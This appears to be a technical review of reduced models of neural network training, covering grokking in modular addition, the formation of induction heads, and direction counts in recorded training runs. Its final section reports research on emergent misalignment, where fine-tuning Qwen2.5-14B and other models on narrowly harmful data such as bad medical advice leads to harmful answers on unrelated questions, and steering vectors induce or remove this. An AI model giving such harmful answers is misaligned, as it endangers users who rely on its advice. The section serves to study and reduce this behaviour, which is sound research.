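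Musat simulated this motion for addition modulo 37, training on 70 per cent of the addition table. The training loss was exactly zero throughout. Test accuracy stayed at chance for about 500 steps and became perfect after about 2,000, while the embeddings formed circles. Memorisation can't explain the delay, because the training data was already memorised at the start. The derivation doesn't cover deeper networks or cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification.

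### Circles and frequencies

The circles show another limit of the parallelogram theory. In modular addition the numbers wrap around, as on a clock, where 1 + 5 and 2 + 4 both give 6. If the embeddings are the positions on the clock face, the embeddings of 1 and 5 add up to a vector of length 1, measured in radii, and those of 2 and 4 to a vector of length 1.73. Both vectors point towards 3 o'clock, but because their lengths differ, the four embeddings don't form a parallelogram. Networks can still solve the task with these embeddings, because the decoder can respond to the direction of the sum and ignore its length. Liu and colleagues derived their equations for ordinary addition, and suggested measuring distances as the decoder does.

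With ordinary distances, the effective loss cannot explain the circles. For a prime modulus and the full table, symmetry makes the loss the same for all arrangements of a given size centred at zero, so a circle has the same loss as a random cloud of points of that size.

An earlier paper, *Clustering and Alignment* (Musat, 2024), adds the missing force. It studies two-dimensional embeddings of 17 numbers, which form either grids or circles. In its model, sums with the same answer attract each other, sums with different answers repel each other, and a third force aligns sums with the same answer along a common direction from the origin. Musat argues that this third force arises because weight decay keeps the decoder's biases small. Trained networks formed between 0 and 18 circles in 100 runs, depending on the weight decay. A simulation of 17 particles with all three forces at strength 1 formed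 17 circles in 100 runs. Halving the alignment strength gave none and doubling it gave 56, so the close match with trained networks depends on the alignment strength chosen.

Wider networks learn more than one circle. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained 512 ReLU neurons on addition modulo 23. Each neuron's input weights became a cosine wave of a single frequency, and all 11 possible frequencies appeared across the network. Each frequency arranges the numbers around a circle in a different order. A single neuron gives a noisy signal about the answer, but neurons of the same frequency have evenly spread phases, so much of the noise cancels when the output layer adds their outputs.

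This changes what a reduced model should track. In the analysis of He and colleagues, the frequencies compete within each neuron. The winner starts with a large amplitude and an output phase close to twice its input phase, which is the relation that trained neurons satisfy. The initial weights therefore determine which frequency a neuron learns, and interactions between pairs of embeddings don't specify it. The proofs mainly concern networks whose neurons square their input and that are trained on the full table, so they don't cover grokking.

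Training on part of the table has three stages, according to He and colleagues. The network first memorises the examples through a disturbed version of the same competition, which leaves other frequencies mixed into each neuron. It then generalises in two stages, as weight decay removes these extra frequencies and refines the main ones. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) gives theorems for this harder case, covering random splits of the table when p is large.

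## Induction heads reduced to three numbers

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and its attention layers move information between positions in the sequence. A reduced model with only three variables describes how these layers learn one mechanism, the induction head. It predicts the order in which the mechanism's parts form and how the time they take depends on context length.

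### Attention and the induction head

A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, holds a vector hᵢ at each position i. An attention head gives every earlier position j a score hᵢᵀWhⱼ. The softmax function then turns the scores into shares of attention,

exp(hᵢᵀWhⱼ) / Σₖ exp(hᵢᵀWhₖ),

which are positive and add up to 1. The head passes position i the average of the earlier vectors, weighted by these shares. If W is zero, all shares are equal and the head returns a plain average. In ordinary transformers, W is the product of a "query" and a "key" matrix, and further "value" and "output" matrices transform the vectors that the head passes on.

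An induction head continues repeated patterns. If a sequence contains the tokens A B and later A again, the head predicts B. This takes two layers. In the first, a previous-token head copies each token into the position after it, so the position of B also carries A. In the second, the induction head at the later A attends to the position that carries A as its previous token and copies the token there, B, to the output. The rule works for any A and B, so it is a form of in-context learning, in which a model uses new information in its input without changing its weights.

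Olsson and colleagues found in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads form abruptly during the stretch of training when in-context learning improves, and that they never form in one-layer models. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), this stretch lay between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that switching off induction heads in trained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced performance on a synthetic in-context task to chance, while switching off the same number of other heads had little effect. A model with 3 billion parameters also did much worse without its induction heads, but stayed above chance.

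### Items, labels and 28D² weights

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, study a task that requires this mechanism. Each sequence contains N items a₁, …, a_N, each followed by its label bᵢ, and then repeats one of the items as a query. The network must output that item's label. Items and labels are random vectors with D entries, redrawn for every sequence, so memorising them does not help. Each item comes with a random position vector pᵢ, and its label comes with Mpᵢ, where M is a fixed matrix that swaps the two halves of a vector. The network can therefore connect a label to its item only by learning M.

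The network has two attention layers with one head each, followed by an output matrix. It has no MLP layers, the fully connected layers that ordinary transformers place between attention layers. Each head has a single matrix W and no value matrix. Each head appends its output to the vector at each position, which grows from 2D to 4D and then 8D entries. In an ordinary transformer, each head adds its output to a shared vector called the residual stream. The weight matrices have 4D², 16D² and 8D² entries, for a total of 28D², or 28,672 when D = 32.

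### Why only 19 numbers can change

Muşat and colleagues prove that only 19 numbers are needed to describe training, whatever D and N are. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that each step follows the population gradient (the gradient averaged over all possible data), and that the data are isotropic, meaning that rotating them leaves their distribution unchanged. It divides the weight matrices into D × D blocks and tracks how a rotation changes each one.

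1. Assume that every block linking items or labels to one another is a multiple of the identity matrix I, that every block linking positions to positions is a combination of I and M, and that all other blocks are zero.
2. Rotate all items and labels by a matrix E, and all position vectors by a matrix F that commutes with M. The attention scores stay the same and the output rotates together with the correct label, so the loss doesn't change.
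3. The rotated sequences are as likely as the original ones, so both give the same average gradient. For an item-label block G of the gradient, this means G = EᵀGE for every E.
4. If E flips the sign of one coordinate, the equation forces the off-diagonal entries in that row and column to be zero. If E swaps two coordinates, it forces their diagonal entries to be equal. So G is a multiple of I.
5. For position blocks, only rotations that respect M are available, which leaves a combination of I and M. For a block linking items to positions, flipping the sign of the positions alone gives G = −G, so G is zero.

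The gradient therefore has the same form as the weights. Zero weights also have this form, so training that starts from zero preserves it. Each item-label block is described by one number and each position block by two. The first layer has one block of each kind, which gives 3 numbers. The second layer has four of each, which gives 12, and the output matrix has four item-label blocks, which gives 4. The total is 19.

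### The three that form the head

When Muşat and colleagues trained the network with D = 32 and N = 16, only three of the 19 numbers became large:

- α makes each label attend to the item before it, so that it retrieves that item.
- β makes the query attend to the label that has retrieved a matching item.
- γ copies the label that the second layer has found to the output.

Together, the three numbers are exactly an induction head. Muşat and colleagues then repeated the run while allowing only these three to change. The head still formed, slightly sooner than before, so the other 16 weren't needed. The symmetry proof doesn't extend to this smaller set. The gradient may point out of the three-dimensional space, and only the run shows that ignoring this hardly affects the outcome. Gautam Reddy had earlier proposed a model with three matching parameters, but he assumed their role in the attention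 scores instead of deriving it from the weights.

### The order and the timing

For the timing, Muşat and colleagues also assume that all input vectors are perpendicular with length 1 and that the query always repeats the last item. The loss can then be written with two shares of attention. Let u be the share that the last label gives to its item, and v the share that the query gives to the correct label:

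u = e^α/(e^α + 2N − 2),  v = e^(βu)/(e^(βu) + 2N − 1),
L = (1 − γv)² + γ²(1 − v)²/(2N − 1).

The first term of L measures how much of the correct label is missing from the output, and the second measures how much of everything else is mixed in.

At the start α and β are zero, so v is 1/(2N) and the second layer returns the average of the whole context. That average contains a little of the correct label, so γ immediately starts to grow, at the rate (1 − γ)/N. The loss settles near 1 − 1/(2N), which is 0.995 for 100 pairs.

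Once γ is close to 1, β can grow. Even an untrained first layer gives the last label a little of its item, which is enough for the query to begin to find it. But this signal is weak, and for large N

dβ/dt ≈ e^α/(2N²).

The growth of α depends on β, because retrieving the right item is useless until the second layer searches for it. The paper's equations imply that dα/dt is close to β·dβ/dt as long as e^α is much smaller than 2N, so α ≈ β²/2. When β reaches ½, α is only about ⅛.

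Muşat and colleagues prove that γ always reaches ½ first, then β, then α. The time for γ is proportional to N, and the times for β and α are proportional to N². They count the head as formed when all three exceed ½, so doubling the number of pairs makes the head take about four times as long to form.

Their definition marks a point well before the loss falls. With 100 pairs, the equations give times of about 70 units for γ, 9,700 for β and 17,000 for α. At t = 17,000, v is only about 0.504 per cent, up from 0.500 per cent at the start. Substituting α ≈ β²/2 gives dβ/dt ≈ e^(β²/2)/(2N²), so β's growth accelerates so strongly that β would become infinite at about t = 2.5N². The loss therefore stays near 0.995 for about 25,000 units and then drops to almost zero within a few hundred. The length of this plateau also grows as N².

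Muşat and colleagues measured emergence times for several values of N, and the times followed the predicted N² curve. They ran this check inside the three-number model and lowered the threshold for α and β to 0.1 to separate them more clearly. The result confirms the mathematics but doesn't show that an unrestricted transformer needs time proportional to N².

Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Phase Transitions in Attention* that a timescale also can't show whether the change is a true phase transition or just a fast, smooth one. They study the previous-token step alone, using a posterior theory with two order parameters, one for uniform attention and one for attention to the previous token. With softmax attention, the most probable solution jumps from nearly uniform attention to copying at about 300 training sequences. With linear attention, which omits the softmax, the copying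 pattern develops gradually. This jump occurs as the amount of data increases, whereas the three-number model assumes unlimited data and describes change over training time.

### How far the assumptions hold

For the most direct comparison, Muşat and colleagues trained an ordinary attention-only transformer on sequences of eight pairs and a query. The transformer had separate query, key, value and output matrices, random starting weights, a shared residual stream and the AdamW optimiser. They expressed its trained weights in terms of the token and position embeddings. In each layer, the dominant weights lay along the diagonal of a single block or a line next to it. The first layer attended to the previous position, the second matched the query with the retrieved token, and the output matrix read out the token the second layer had found. These patterns correspond to α, β and γ, with some noise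 around them. The comparison doesn't cover the order in which the final weights formed.

This transformer also had a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions for only 32 tokens and 32 positions, so the vectors written by different layers could stay almost perpendicular, much as if they had been concatenated rather than added. In a language model with far more tokens than dimensions, the token directions must overlap, and the proof doesn't cover the resulting interference.

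Starting from zero works because each head has a single matrix W. If W were a product of query and key matrices that both started at zero, each matrix's gradient would be multiplied by the other matrix, so both gradients would be zero and attention would never change. Real networks start from small random weights, so they need additional time for the query and key matrices to grow. Random weights also lie slightly outside the 19-dimensional space. The symmetry argument shows that the space is invariant, which is the second step of the general test of an ansatz, but it doesn't show that departures from the space shrink.

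Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, extend the argument to a broader class of tasks and to any starting weights that already have the required form. In their experiments, randomly initialised weights moved towards that form, but they don't prove that this must happen. In a three-layer transformer, where three different pairs of layers can form an induction head, the starting weights determined which pair did. The paper also argues that the invariant space is preserved with MLP layers if the MLP weights have a matching form, but this argument rests partly on a sketch that treats value matrices as learnable.

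Random symmetric data are the furthest from natural text, where many tokens have a usual successor. In Musat and colleagues' version of the task, common tokens have fixed partners, and the network needs a fourth number to memorise them. The network learns these partners first, and the induction head then receives a useful gradient only from examples that the network can't predict from memory. If these make up 10 per cent of the data, the head's gradient falls to about a tenth of its size and the head forms later. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) trains networks on a problem that requires more than matching and copying. They must infer from the examples which of three tasks applies, and they learn in three phases with different attention patterns. Accuracy is about a third in the first phase, 75 per cent in the second and 100 per cent in the third.

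### Holding parts of the circuit fixed

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, looked for the interacting parts by experiment. Their two-layer transformers were given two labelled pictures of handwritten characters, then a third picture that matched one of them, and had to output its label. The labels changed from sequence to sequence. Accuracy first stalled at 50 per cent, when the network gave equal weight to the two labels in the context, and then rose abruptly. The three-number model has a similar plateau, because its network outputs an average of the context at that stage.

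To find the cause of the delay, Singh and colleagues "clamped" parts of the computation, setting their activations to the values of a finished circuit from the start of training while the rest learned normally. They identified three subcircuits: attending to the previous token and copying it forward, matching the query with the copied token, and copying the label to the output. These correspond to α, β and γ. The table compares their results with what the equations of Muşat and colleagues imply when the number of pairs N is large.

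| Clamped part | Loss in the experiment | Three-number model, large N |
|---|---|---|
| None | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps | Drop at about 2.5N² |
| Previous-token step | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 steps | Drop at about 1.5N |
| Label copying | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps | Drop at about 2.5N² |
| Previous-token step and label copying | Closer to an exponential fall | Drop at about N |
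| Previous-token step and matching | Smooth exponential fall | Smooth exponential fall |

In the model, providing the previous-token step helps so much because each label then carries its item in full instead of a fraction of about 1/(2N), which removes a factor of N from the delay. With 100 pairs, the loss would drop after about 150 units of time instead of 25,000. Olsson and colleagues had made a related change to language models by building the previous token into the attention calculation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recounts that one-layer models then gained in-context learning, and that the transition in deeper models came earlier.

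The model matches the experiment less well for label copying. In the model, γ forms so early that providing it saves almost no time, but in the experiment, clamping label copying clearly shortened the drop. One reason is that the context has only two pairs, so N and N² are too close to separate the stages. Another is that the simplified transformer has no value matrix, so it has less to learn before it can copy a label.

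Using more distinct characters slowed only matching, and using more distinct labels slowed only copying. The three-number model can't reproduce this, because its items and labels are new random vectors in every sequence and N is the only property of the data that enters its equations. It also has just one head per layer, whereas the full network of Singh and colleagues had eight in its second layer, several of which became induction heads. Removing the strongest head lowered accuracy by only about 1 per cent, because the others made up for it. Each head could also learn the task alone, but more slowly than the full network did. The clamping experiments used only the strongest head.

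### Steady data and an abrupt change

An abrupt change might also come from the data, if especially useful text happened to arrive just before it. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, tested this in Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 14 to 160 million parameters. They estimated how giving more weight to each training sample from around the time the heads formed would change an induction head's score, then retrained the models to check the estimates. Removing the most influential samples, at most 10 per cent of the total, delayed the heads' formation, and duplicating those samples made the heads form sooner. Removing or duplicating the same number of random samples had no such effect.

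The heads appeared abruptly, but the influential samples were spread evenly over the window, and their timing hardly mattered. When Chen and colleagues replaced the influential samples in steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential ones from earlier or later steps, the heads developed better than with random replacements. The induction score still rose when the researchers ignored the gradients of 95 per cent of the samples in the window. They conclude that the heads form through steady accumulation, with a sudden transition once the number of training tokens passes a critical threshold.

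The three-number model shows how learning can change suddenly without any special threshold in the data. Every step uses the same distribution, but progress on β and α speeds up further progress. With 100 pairs, β grows about a hundred times faster at β = 3 than at β = 0. The sudden change supports the general explanation more than these three variables in particular, since any model that slowly leaves an unstable plateau would also change abruptly on a fixed distribution.

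The most influential 10 per cent of samples, however, accounted for up to half of the total influence, and many of them were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX and even meaningless repeated strings. The three-number model has no counterpart to these differences because all its sequences are statistically alike. The 2026 extension by Musat and colleagues does have one, as they prove that if the relevant pair appears b times in a long context, the average gradient that builds the induction head is about b times as large.

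## How many directions real training runs use

The reduced models described so far assume a form and derive how a few variables change. Researchers can also record the weights of an ordinary network while it trains and count how many directions the run used. The count is often small, but whether that supports a reduced model depends on what they counted and what count a run with no structure would have given.

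### Counting directions in a recorded run

Suppose a researcher saves all the weights at several checkpoints, θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_T. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the checkpoints are most spread out, then the perpendicular direction in which they are next most spread out, and so on. The k-th direction, called component k, accounts for a share ρₖ of the total variance. Some researchers instead analyse the updates vₜ = θₜ₊₁ − θₜ, which describe how the weights moved between checkpoints.

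One way to judge the leading components is reconstruction: keep only those components of the change from θ₀ to θ_T, and test the resulting network. Another is to condense all the shares into the participation ratio,

PR = 1/Σₖρₖ².

If K directions have equal shares of the total, the participation ratio (PR) is K. Small shares hardly affect it. For example, if one direction has half the total and 50 others have 1 per cent each, PR is 3.9, but it takes 41 directions to reach 90 per cent of the total.

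Weights, gradients, outputs and hidden representations can each be low-dimensional even when the others are not. If training adds tM to a weight matrix, where M is fixed and t grows, the weights move in a single direction. But the layer's summed inputs change by tMh, where h is the previous layer's activation vector, and across examples these changes can span as many directions as the rank of M. Conversely, weights can move in many directions without affecting the output, for example when a ReLU neuron's input weights grow and its output weights shrink by the same factor. The assumption that representations change along one direction is about activations, so counting the directions in which the weights move can't confirm it.

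### Steep directions and useful directions

In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) measured how much of the gradient lies in the directions in which the loss curves most sharply. These directions are the leading eigenvectors of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. In a task with k classes, about k of the Hessian's eigenvalues are much larger than the rest. For a fully connected network trained on MNIST, and a convolutional network and a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the share of the gradient's squared length in the ten directions of highest curvature soon rose to nearly 1. The space spanned by these ten directions changed little after about the first hundred steps, while the space spanned by the next ten kept changing.

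To first order, a gradient step of size η lowers the loss by η|g|², where g is the gradient. If nearly all of g lies in ten directions, moving in those directions alone should lower the loss almost as much. Gur-Ari and colleagues therefore suggested that learning may happen mostly in this small space. But a measure of the alignment that takes less compute was also high, at 0.86, when the labels were random, so alignment isn't a sign that a network is learning useful features.

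Song, Ahn and Yun (2025), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, tested the suggestion. They trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a transformer until the part of the gradient along the steep directions made up at least 95 per cent of its length, or about 90 per cent of its squared length. From then on, they projected every update either onto the steep directions, which they recomputed at each step, or onto all the others. The loss stopped falling when they kept only the steep part, but fell as fast as in ordinary training when they kept only the rest. The convolutional network was only about 53 per cent accurate at the switch, so the result wasn't due to training having nearly finished.

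The alignment comes mostly from the noise of small batches. When Song and colleagues switched to the full dataset at each step, with a small learning rate, the alignment disappeared at once, and it returned when they switched back. They reproduce this with the loss (1000x² + y²)/2, split into two batches that add or subtract 100xy. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, full-batch training shrinks x by 10 per cent per step until the gradient points along y. With single batches, x keeps fluctuating by about 0.023y. Because the loss is steep along x, the gradient's x-component is then typically 23 times its y-component. But the steps along x only undo the disturbance from earlier batches, so all the lasting progress is along y.

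A gradient's direction can therefore be a poor guide to where the weights are going. Momentum and the Adam optimiser seem to help partly by favouring the flatter directions. In the small transformer, Adam with momentum had an average effective learning rate of 0.0004 in the steep directions and 2.7 in the others. Plain gradient descent had a rate of 0.01 in both.

Later work keeps this distinction. *Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations* argues that the steep directions explain how the curvature of the loss changes, not how the loss falls. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (Deng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an alignment that first falls, then rises and stays high.

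The flatter directions also differ in how useful they are. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) sorts directions by what training does to a small change in the initial weights. Training worked when confined to about 300 of the directions in which such changes shrink, but it needed about 4,000 of the directions in which they persist almost unchanged.

### What a random walk looks like

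PCA of checkpoints has a different problem, which Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out. A random walk takes every step in a new random direction, so it has no preferred directions. If it has far more dimensions than steps, the steps are almost perpendicular to one another. With steps of length 1, the inner product of the positions after s and t steps is then about min(s, t), because the two positions have only the earlier steps in common. After centring, the eigenvectors of this matrix of inner products are cosines in time, and component k has the share

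ρₖ = 6/(π²k²).

The first component therefore accounts for 61 per cent of the variance, the first two for 76 per cent and the first twelve for 95 per cent. The participation ratio of the walk is exactly 2.5, whatever its length. But the updates are perpendicular and equally long, so their participation ratio equals the number of steps, and by that count a 1,000-step walk uses 1,000 directions rather than 2.5.

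The cosines also make a plot of one component against another a smooth curve, so a smooth arc in a plot of a training run is not evidence of structure.

Drift makes the first component larger still. If each step is a random vector of length 1 plus a fixed vector of length μ, the drift accounts for μ²n/(μ²n + 2) of the variance after n steps. For n = 1,000 and μ = 0.2, that is 95 per cent. A dominant first component therefore shows only that the weights moved fairly consistently in one direction. In ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that the first component dominated and the others generally followed the random-walk formula.

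They also show that when the curvature of the loss differs between directions, PCA mostly picks out the flattest ones, because the weights wander furthest there. So the few directions that PCA finds in checkpoints can be quite different from the few that contain the gradient.

### A shared path in prediction space

Comparing many runs helps to distinguish patterns that recur across runs from accidents of a single run. In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) compared networks by their outputs, which can be compared even when the weights differ. They represented each network by the class probabilities it assigns to every image in a dataset. For the CIFAR-10 training set, each network is then a point in a space of 450,000 dimensions.

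The experiment covered 2,296 configurations, which differed in architecture, size, optimiser, weight decay, data augmentation and random starting weights, and produced 151,407 snapshots of the networks during training. A method related to PCA, which uses the distances between snapshots, preserved 76 per cent of the structure in three dimensions and 98 per cent in fifty. Three dimensions preserved 84 per cent in a smaller experiment on ImageNet, and 63 per cent for predictions on CIFAR-10 test images.

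These percentages alone don't rule out chance, since a single random walk would score about 92 per cent in three dimensions on the same measure. But thousands of independent walks would head in unrelated directions, while these runs stayed close together. Some similarity is unavoidable, because the networks start near uniform guesses and most end near the correct labels. Their similar detour from the shortest path between those points is more informative, and may have occurred because they all learned easy images before confusing ones. Networks that had first fitted random labels also soon joined the common path.

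Architecture had the largest effect on the path, followed by the optimiser. A larger residual network followed much the same path as a smaller one, but faster. Mao and colleagues give good evidence that different networks learn to classify images in a similar order. They don't show that the networks use the same features, because networks with identical outputs can have different hidden representations.

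### Rebuilding a grokked network

In *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, Xu (2025) counted directions in weight space for transformers with 315,000 to 2.2 million weights that learned addition, multiplication and x² + y² modulo 97 at the same time. In all 15 runs, two to six components of the checkpoints were enough to restore 95 per cent of the trained network's accuracy on every task. Restoring 99 per cent took between 3 and 16 components in 13 of the runs, and more than 30 in the other two. The x² + y² task accounted for most of the extra components, which hold very little variance.

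The straight line from the initial to the final weights is a single direction that rebuilds the final network perfectly, so the number of components needed measures how well PCA captures that line, not how many directions learning required. Xu measures positions from the initial weights. For a pure random walk measured this way, the first component would hold 81 per cent of the variance, and the first three would recover 93 per cent of the squared distance from start to finish.

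The same runs show that a simple path through weight space need not mean a simple change of representation. When Xu reduced the change in every weight matrix to rank 64, which is half or a quarter of full rank, accuracy fell to between 3 and 87 per cent. The weights had moved in few directions overall, but those directions changed each matrix along many dimensions. Part of the contrast may arise because the two methods keep different amounts. Three components captured over 96 per cent of the path's variance, while rank-50 approximations captured only about 88 per cent of the squared change in the matrices.

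A companion study, Xu's *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), includes a random-walk comparison. The first component of the attention weights held 68 to 83 per cent of the variance, which was 5 to 20 standard deviations above the random walk. This rules out a walk without drift. Runs without weight decay did not grok but also had a fairly large first component, so a large first component is not specific to grokking.

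The companion study also tested whether the directions found in an earlier run were enough for learning. It repeated training while shrinking the part of the gradient outside 16 of these directions. Shrinking this part delayed grokking, and grokking never occurred in the 12 runs that removed it entirely. But the 16 directions lay entirely in the attention matrices, so removing the rest left the embeddings and other layers with no gradient, which could explain the failure. Song and colleagues cite work in which a small ResNet trained successfully within 15 directions taken from recorded runs.

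### Modes that change the output

Honarvar (2026), in *Mode Dynamics*, connects directions in weight space to their effects on the output. The method has four steps.

1. Decompose the recorded updates into perpendicular directions uₖ, called modes, so that vₜ = Σₖaₖₜuₖ.
2. At each checkpoint, calculate φₖ, the rate at which the output changes as the weights move along uₖ.
3. Approximate the change in output between checkpoints by Σₖaₖₜφₖ.
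4. Calculate the participation ratio from the squared sizes of the terms aₖₜφₖ.

The ratio therefore counts directions by their effect on the output, rather than by how far the weights moved.

In the simplest experiment, networks with one hidden layer learned the sine function. One mode could not reproduce the change in output. Ten modes reproduced it with an average R² of 0.998 (1 is a perfect match) after 20,000 steps, but the match got worse later in training. Equally large sets of random directions did poorly. The modes also did poorly when Honarvar calculated their effects only at the initial weights, which indicates that training was not lazy.

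Honarvar then trained 675 small transformers on three tasks: copying a token, continuing a repeated pattern (induction) and memorising random labels. After 50,000 steps, the average participation ratios were 3.8 for copying, 11.0 for induction and 13.0 for random labels. The number of layers affected the ratio less than the task did. If the weights had moved only along the three directions in the reduced model of an induction head, the ratio could not have exceeded 3. But the experiment had no test set, so the networks may have memorised some of the induction sequences instead of learning the rule.

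The numbers also depend on how the modes are counted. In one induction setting, Honarvar added up each mode's effects over five stages of training before calculating the shares, and the ratio was only about 2. Saving the weights every 1,000 steps instead of every 100 gave a similar number of important modes, but the spaces spanned by the five leading modes overlapped by only about half. The individual modes therefore depend partly on how often the weights are saved.

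Analysing updates avoids the random-walk effect, but a smooth training path can also produce a small count of directions. When training uses the full dataset at every step, consecutive updates point in nearly the same direction. The path then turns slowly and uses fewer directions than it has steps, even if its turns are random. Comparing the modes with random sets of directions doesn't test for this.

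A suppression test gives better evidence that the modes matter. Honarvar trained a one-layer transformer on an induction task, then retrained it from the same initial weights with the leading modes removed from every gradient. One control removed other modes along which the weights had moved about as far as along the leading ones. Another removed directions made by shuffling the leading modes' entries within each weight matrix or vector. The table gives accuracy on unseen sequences after 7,000 steps, which was 95.7 per cent without suppression.

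| Modes removed | Leading modes | Modes with similar motion | Shuffled modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.8% | 89.1% | 95.7% |
| 3 | 21.5% | 86.1% | 96.0% |
| 5 | 38.6% | 87.0% | 95.8% |

These directions therefore contributed to learning, unlike the steep directions in Song and colleagues' experiments. Removing five modes did less harm than removing one, so the damage doesn't always grow with the number of modes removed. Training ended after 10,000 steps, when average accuracy was still below 50 per cent, and the networks might have learned the task another way given more time. The task needed only one layer, so the result doesn't show how the two-layer induction head forms.

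The largest test used 51 public checkpoints of the Pythia model with 70 million weights. On new text, 20 of the 50 modes reproduced the change in the scores for all possible next tokens with an R² of 0.967. But the reconstruction's most likely token never matched the real model's, which is possible because R² covers all 50,304 scores and the most likely token depends only on the highest. With twice as many checkpoints and 80 of the resulting 100 modes, agreement rose to 64 per cent.

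An analysis of 51 checkpoints can find at most 50 directions, because they give only 50 updates. The participation ratio was 16.7 for motion and 5.1 for effects on the output. A random walk with equal steps would have a participation ratio of 50 for motion, though unequal intervals and a changing learning rate would reduce it. The five modes with the largest output effects gave an R² of 0.728, while the five with the most motion gave 0.134. Variance in weight space therefore poorly predicts which directions affect the model's behaviour.

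### From directions to an equation

The decomposition vₜ = Σₖaₖₜuₖ is exact for every recorded run, even a random walk. But its modes and amplitudes are computed from the completed recording, so it can't predict the next update. A predictive model needs a closed set of amplitudes, meaning that their next values can be computed from their current ones, and PCA doesn't test for this.

PCA can even discard the variable that matters most. In the two-variable example at the start, about 98 per cent of the variance over the first six units of time is along u. An equation for u alone fits this period well but omits the growth of v, which later takes the run to a different solution.

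A very compact description can preserve some properties of training without providing such a rule. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa, 2026) reduces each snapshot of a network with about 50,000 weights to a single number. These numbers are enough to identify the learning rates at which two almost identical networks drift apart. However, the method calculates each number from the snapshot's distances to all the others, including later ones, and the number doesn't correspond to any feature.

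In the aligned linear network, by contrast, the correlations in the data determine, before training starts, the directions and the order in which the network learns them. A comparable test for recorded modes would be to fit a rule to some runs and use it to predict others with new initial weights or data. This requires the same modes to recur from run to run, and Honarvar has not yet tested whether they do. Honarvar suggests estimating the modes early in training to see whether they predict later behaviour.

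## Whether features keep their direction in fine-tuned language models

Fine-tuning makes it possible to test directly whether a hidden representation changes along one line, because researchers can compare a language model's activations before and after. In fine-tuning, an already trained model trains further on a smaller, more specialised dataset or, in reinforcement learning, on rewards for its own answers. The simplest reduced model of this process would be

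h(x) → h(x) + c(x, t)v,

where h(x) is the residual stream at some layer, v is a fixed direction, and c(x, t) is the distance that input x has moved along v by time t. A mode in a deep linear network follows the same pattern of fixed direction and growing strength.

The formula combines three claims, and evidence for one need not support the others. The first is that the change has rank one, so all inputs move along the same line. The second is that the direction v stays constant during training. The third is that movement along v causes the new behaviour, which researchers can check by adding v to the original model or removing it from the fine-tuned one.

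Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular fine-tuning method, freezes a weight matrix and trains a small correction called an adapter. A rank-one adapter is baᵀ, where a and b are trainable vectors, so for input h it changes the layer's output by (a·h)b. The first claim therefore holds by construction at that layer, with b as v and a·h as c. Later layers are nonlinear, so the change need not stay on one line there.

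### A direction for misalignment

The strongest support for the causal claim comes from emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrowly harmful data, such as bad medical advice, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports the effect in three model families, in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters, and in fine-tuning with a single rank-one adapter.

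In companion experiments, the same researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 48 layers, on bad medical advice. At each layer, they subtracted the average activation on aligned answers from the average on misaligned ones. Adding the resulting vector to the original chat model at a middle layer made up to 50 per cent of its answers misaligned. A version with nine rank-one adapters gave misaligned answers 11.25 per cent of the time. Removing each layer's own vector reduced this to zero, and removing one vector throughout the network reduced it to 1 per cent. Removing a vector taken from the nine-adapter model also cut misaligned answers from 20.2 to 4.5 per cent in a model with 336 adapters trained on reckless sports advice.

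One direction can therefore control the behaviour in several models, but it isn't necessarily the direction that training adds. When the researchers trained a single rank-one adapter, its vector b had a cosine of only 0.04 with the difference vector at the same layer. Two random vectors in the model's 5,120 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.014, so the two directions were barely related. Different directions at one layer can still have similar effects in later layers. Both of these directions caused misalignment, and the changes they produced in later layers reached a cosine of 0.42.

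Of the nine adapters, two responded mainly to medical misalignment and six to misalignment in general, although classifiers that used the adapters' coefficients were at most 69 per cent accurate. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found moderate to high overlap between the subspace spanned by activation changes on training prompts and the one spanned by changes on evaluation prompts. This suggests a few shared directions rather than exactly one. Activations from before the narrow fine-tuning also predicted how misaligned the answers to different questions would become, so c(x, t) depends on what the model already represents.

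*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* shows that a model can also learn a direction for narrow misalignment if the loss includes a KL divergence penalty on changes in its output probabilities. The solution for general misalignment has a lower loss, withstands perturbations better and has more influence on the model's predictions for pretraining text. But a lower final loss doesn't fully explain why training finds the general solution. In the reduced models of small networks, the network learns the direction that grows fastest at the start, so measuring the early growth rates of the two solutions would be a more direct test.

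### Does the direction turn while it forms?

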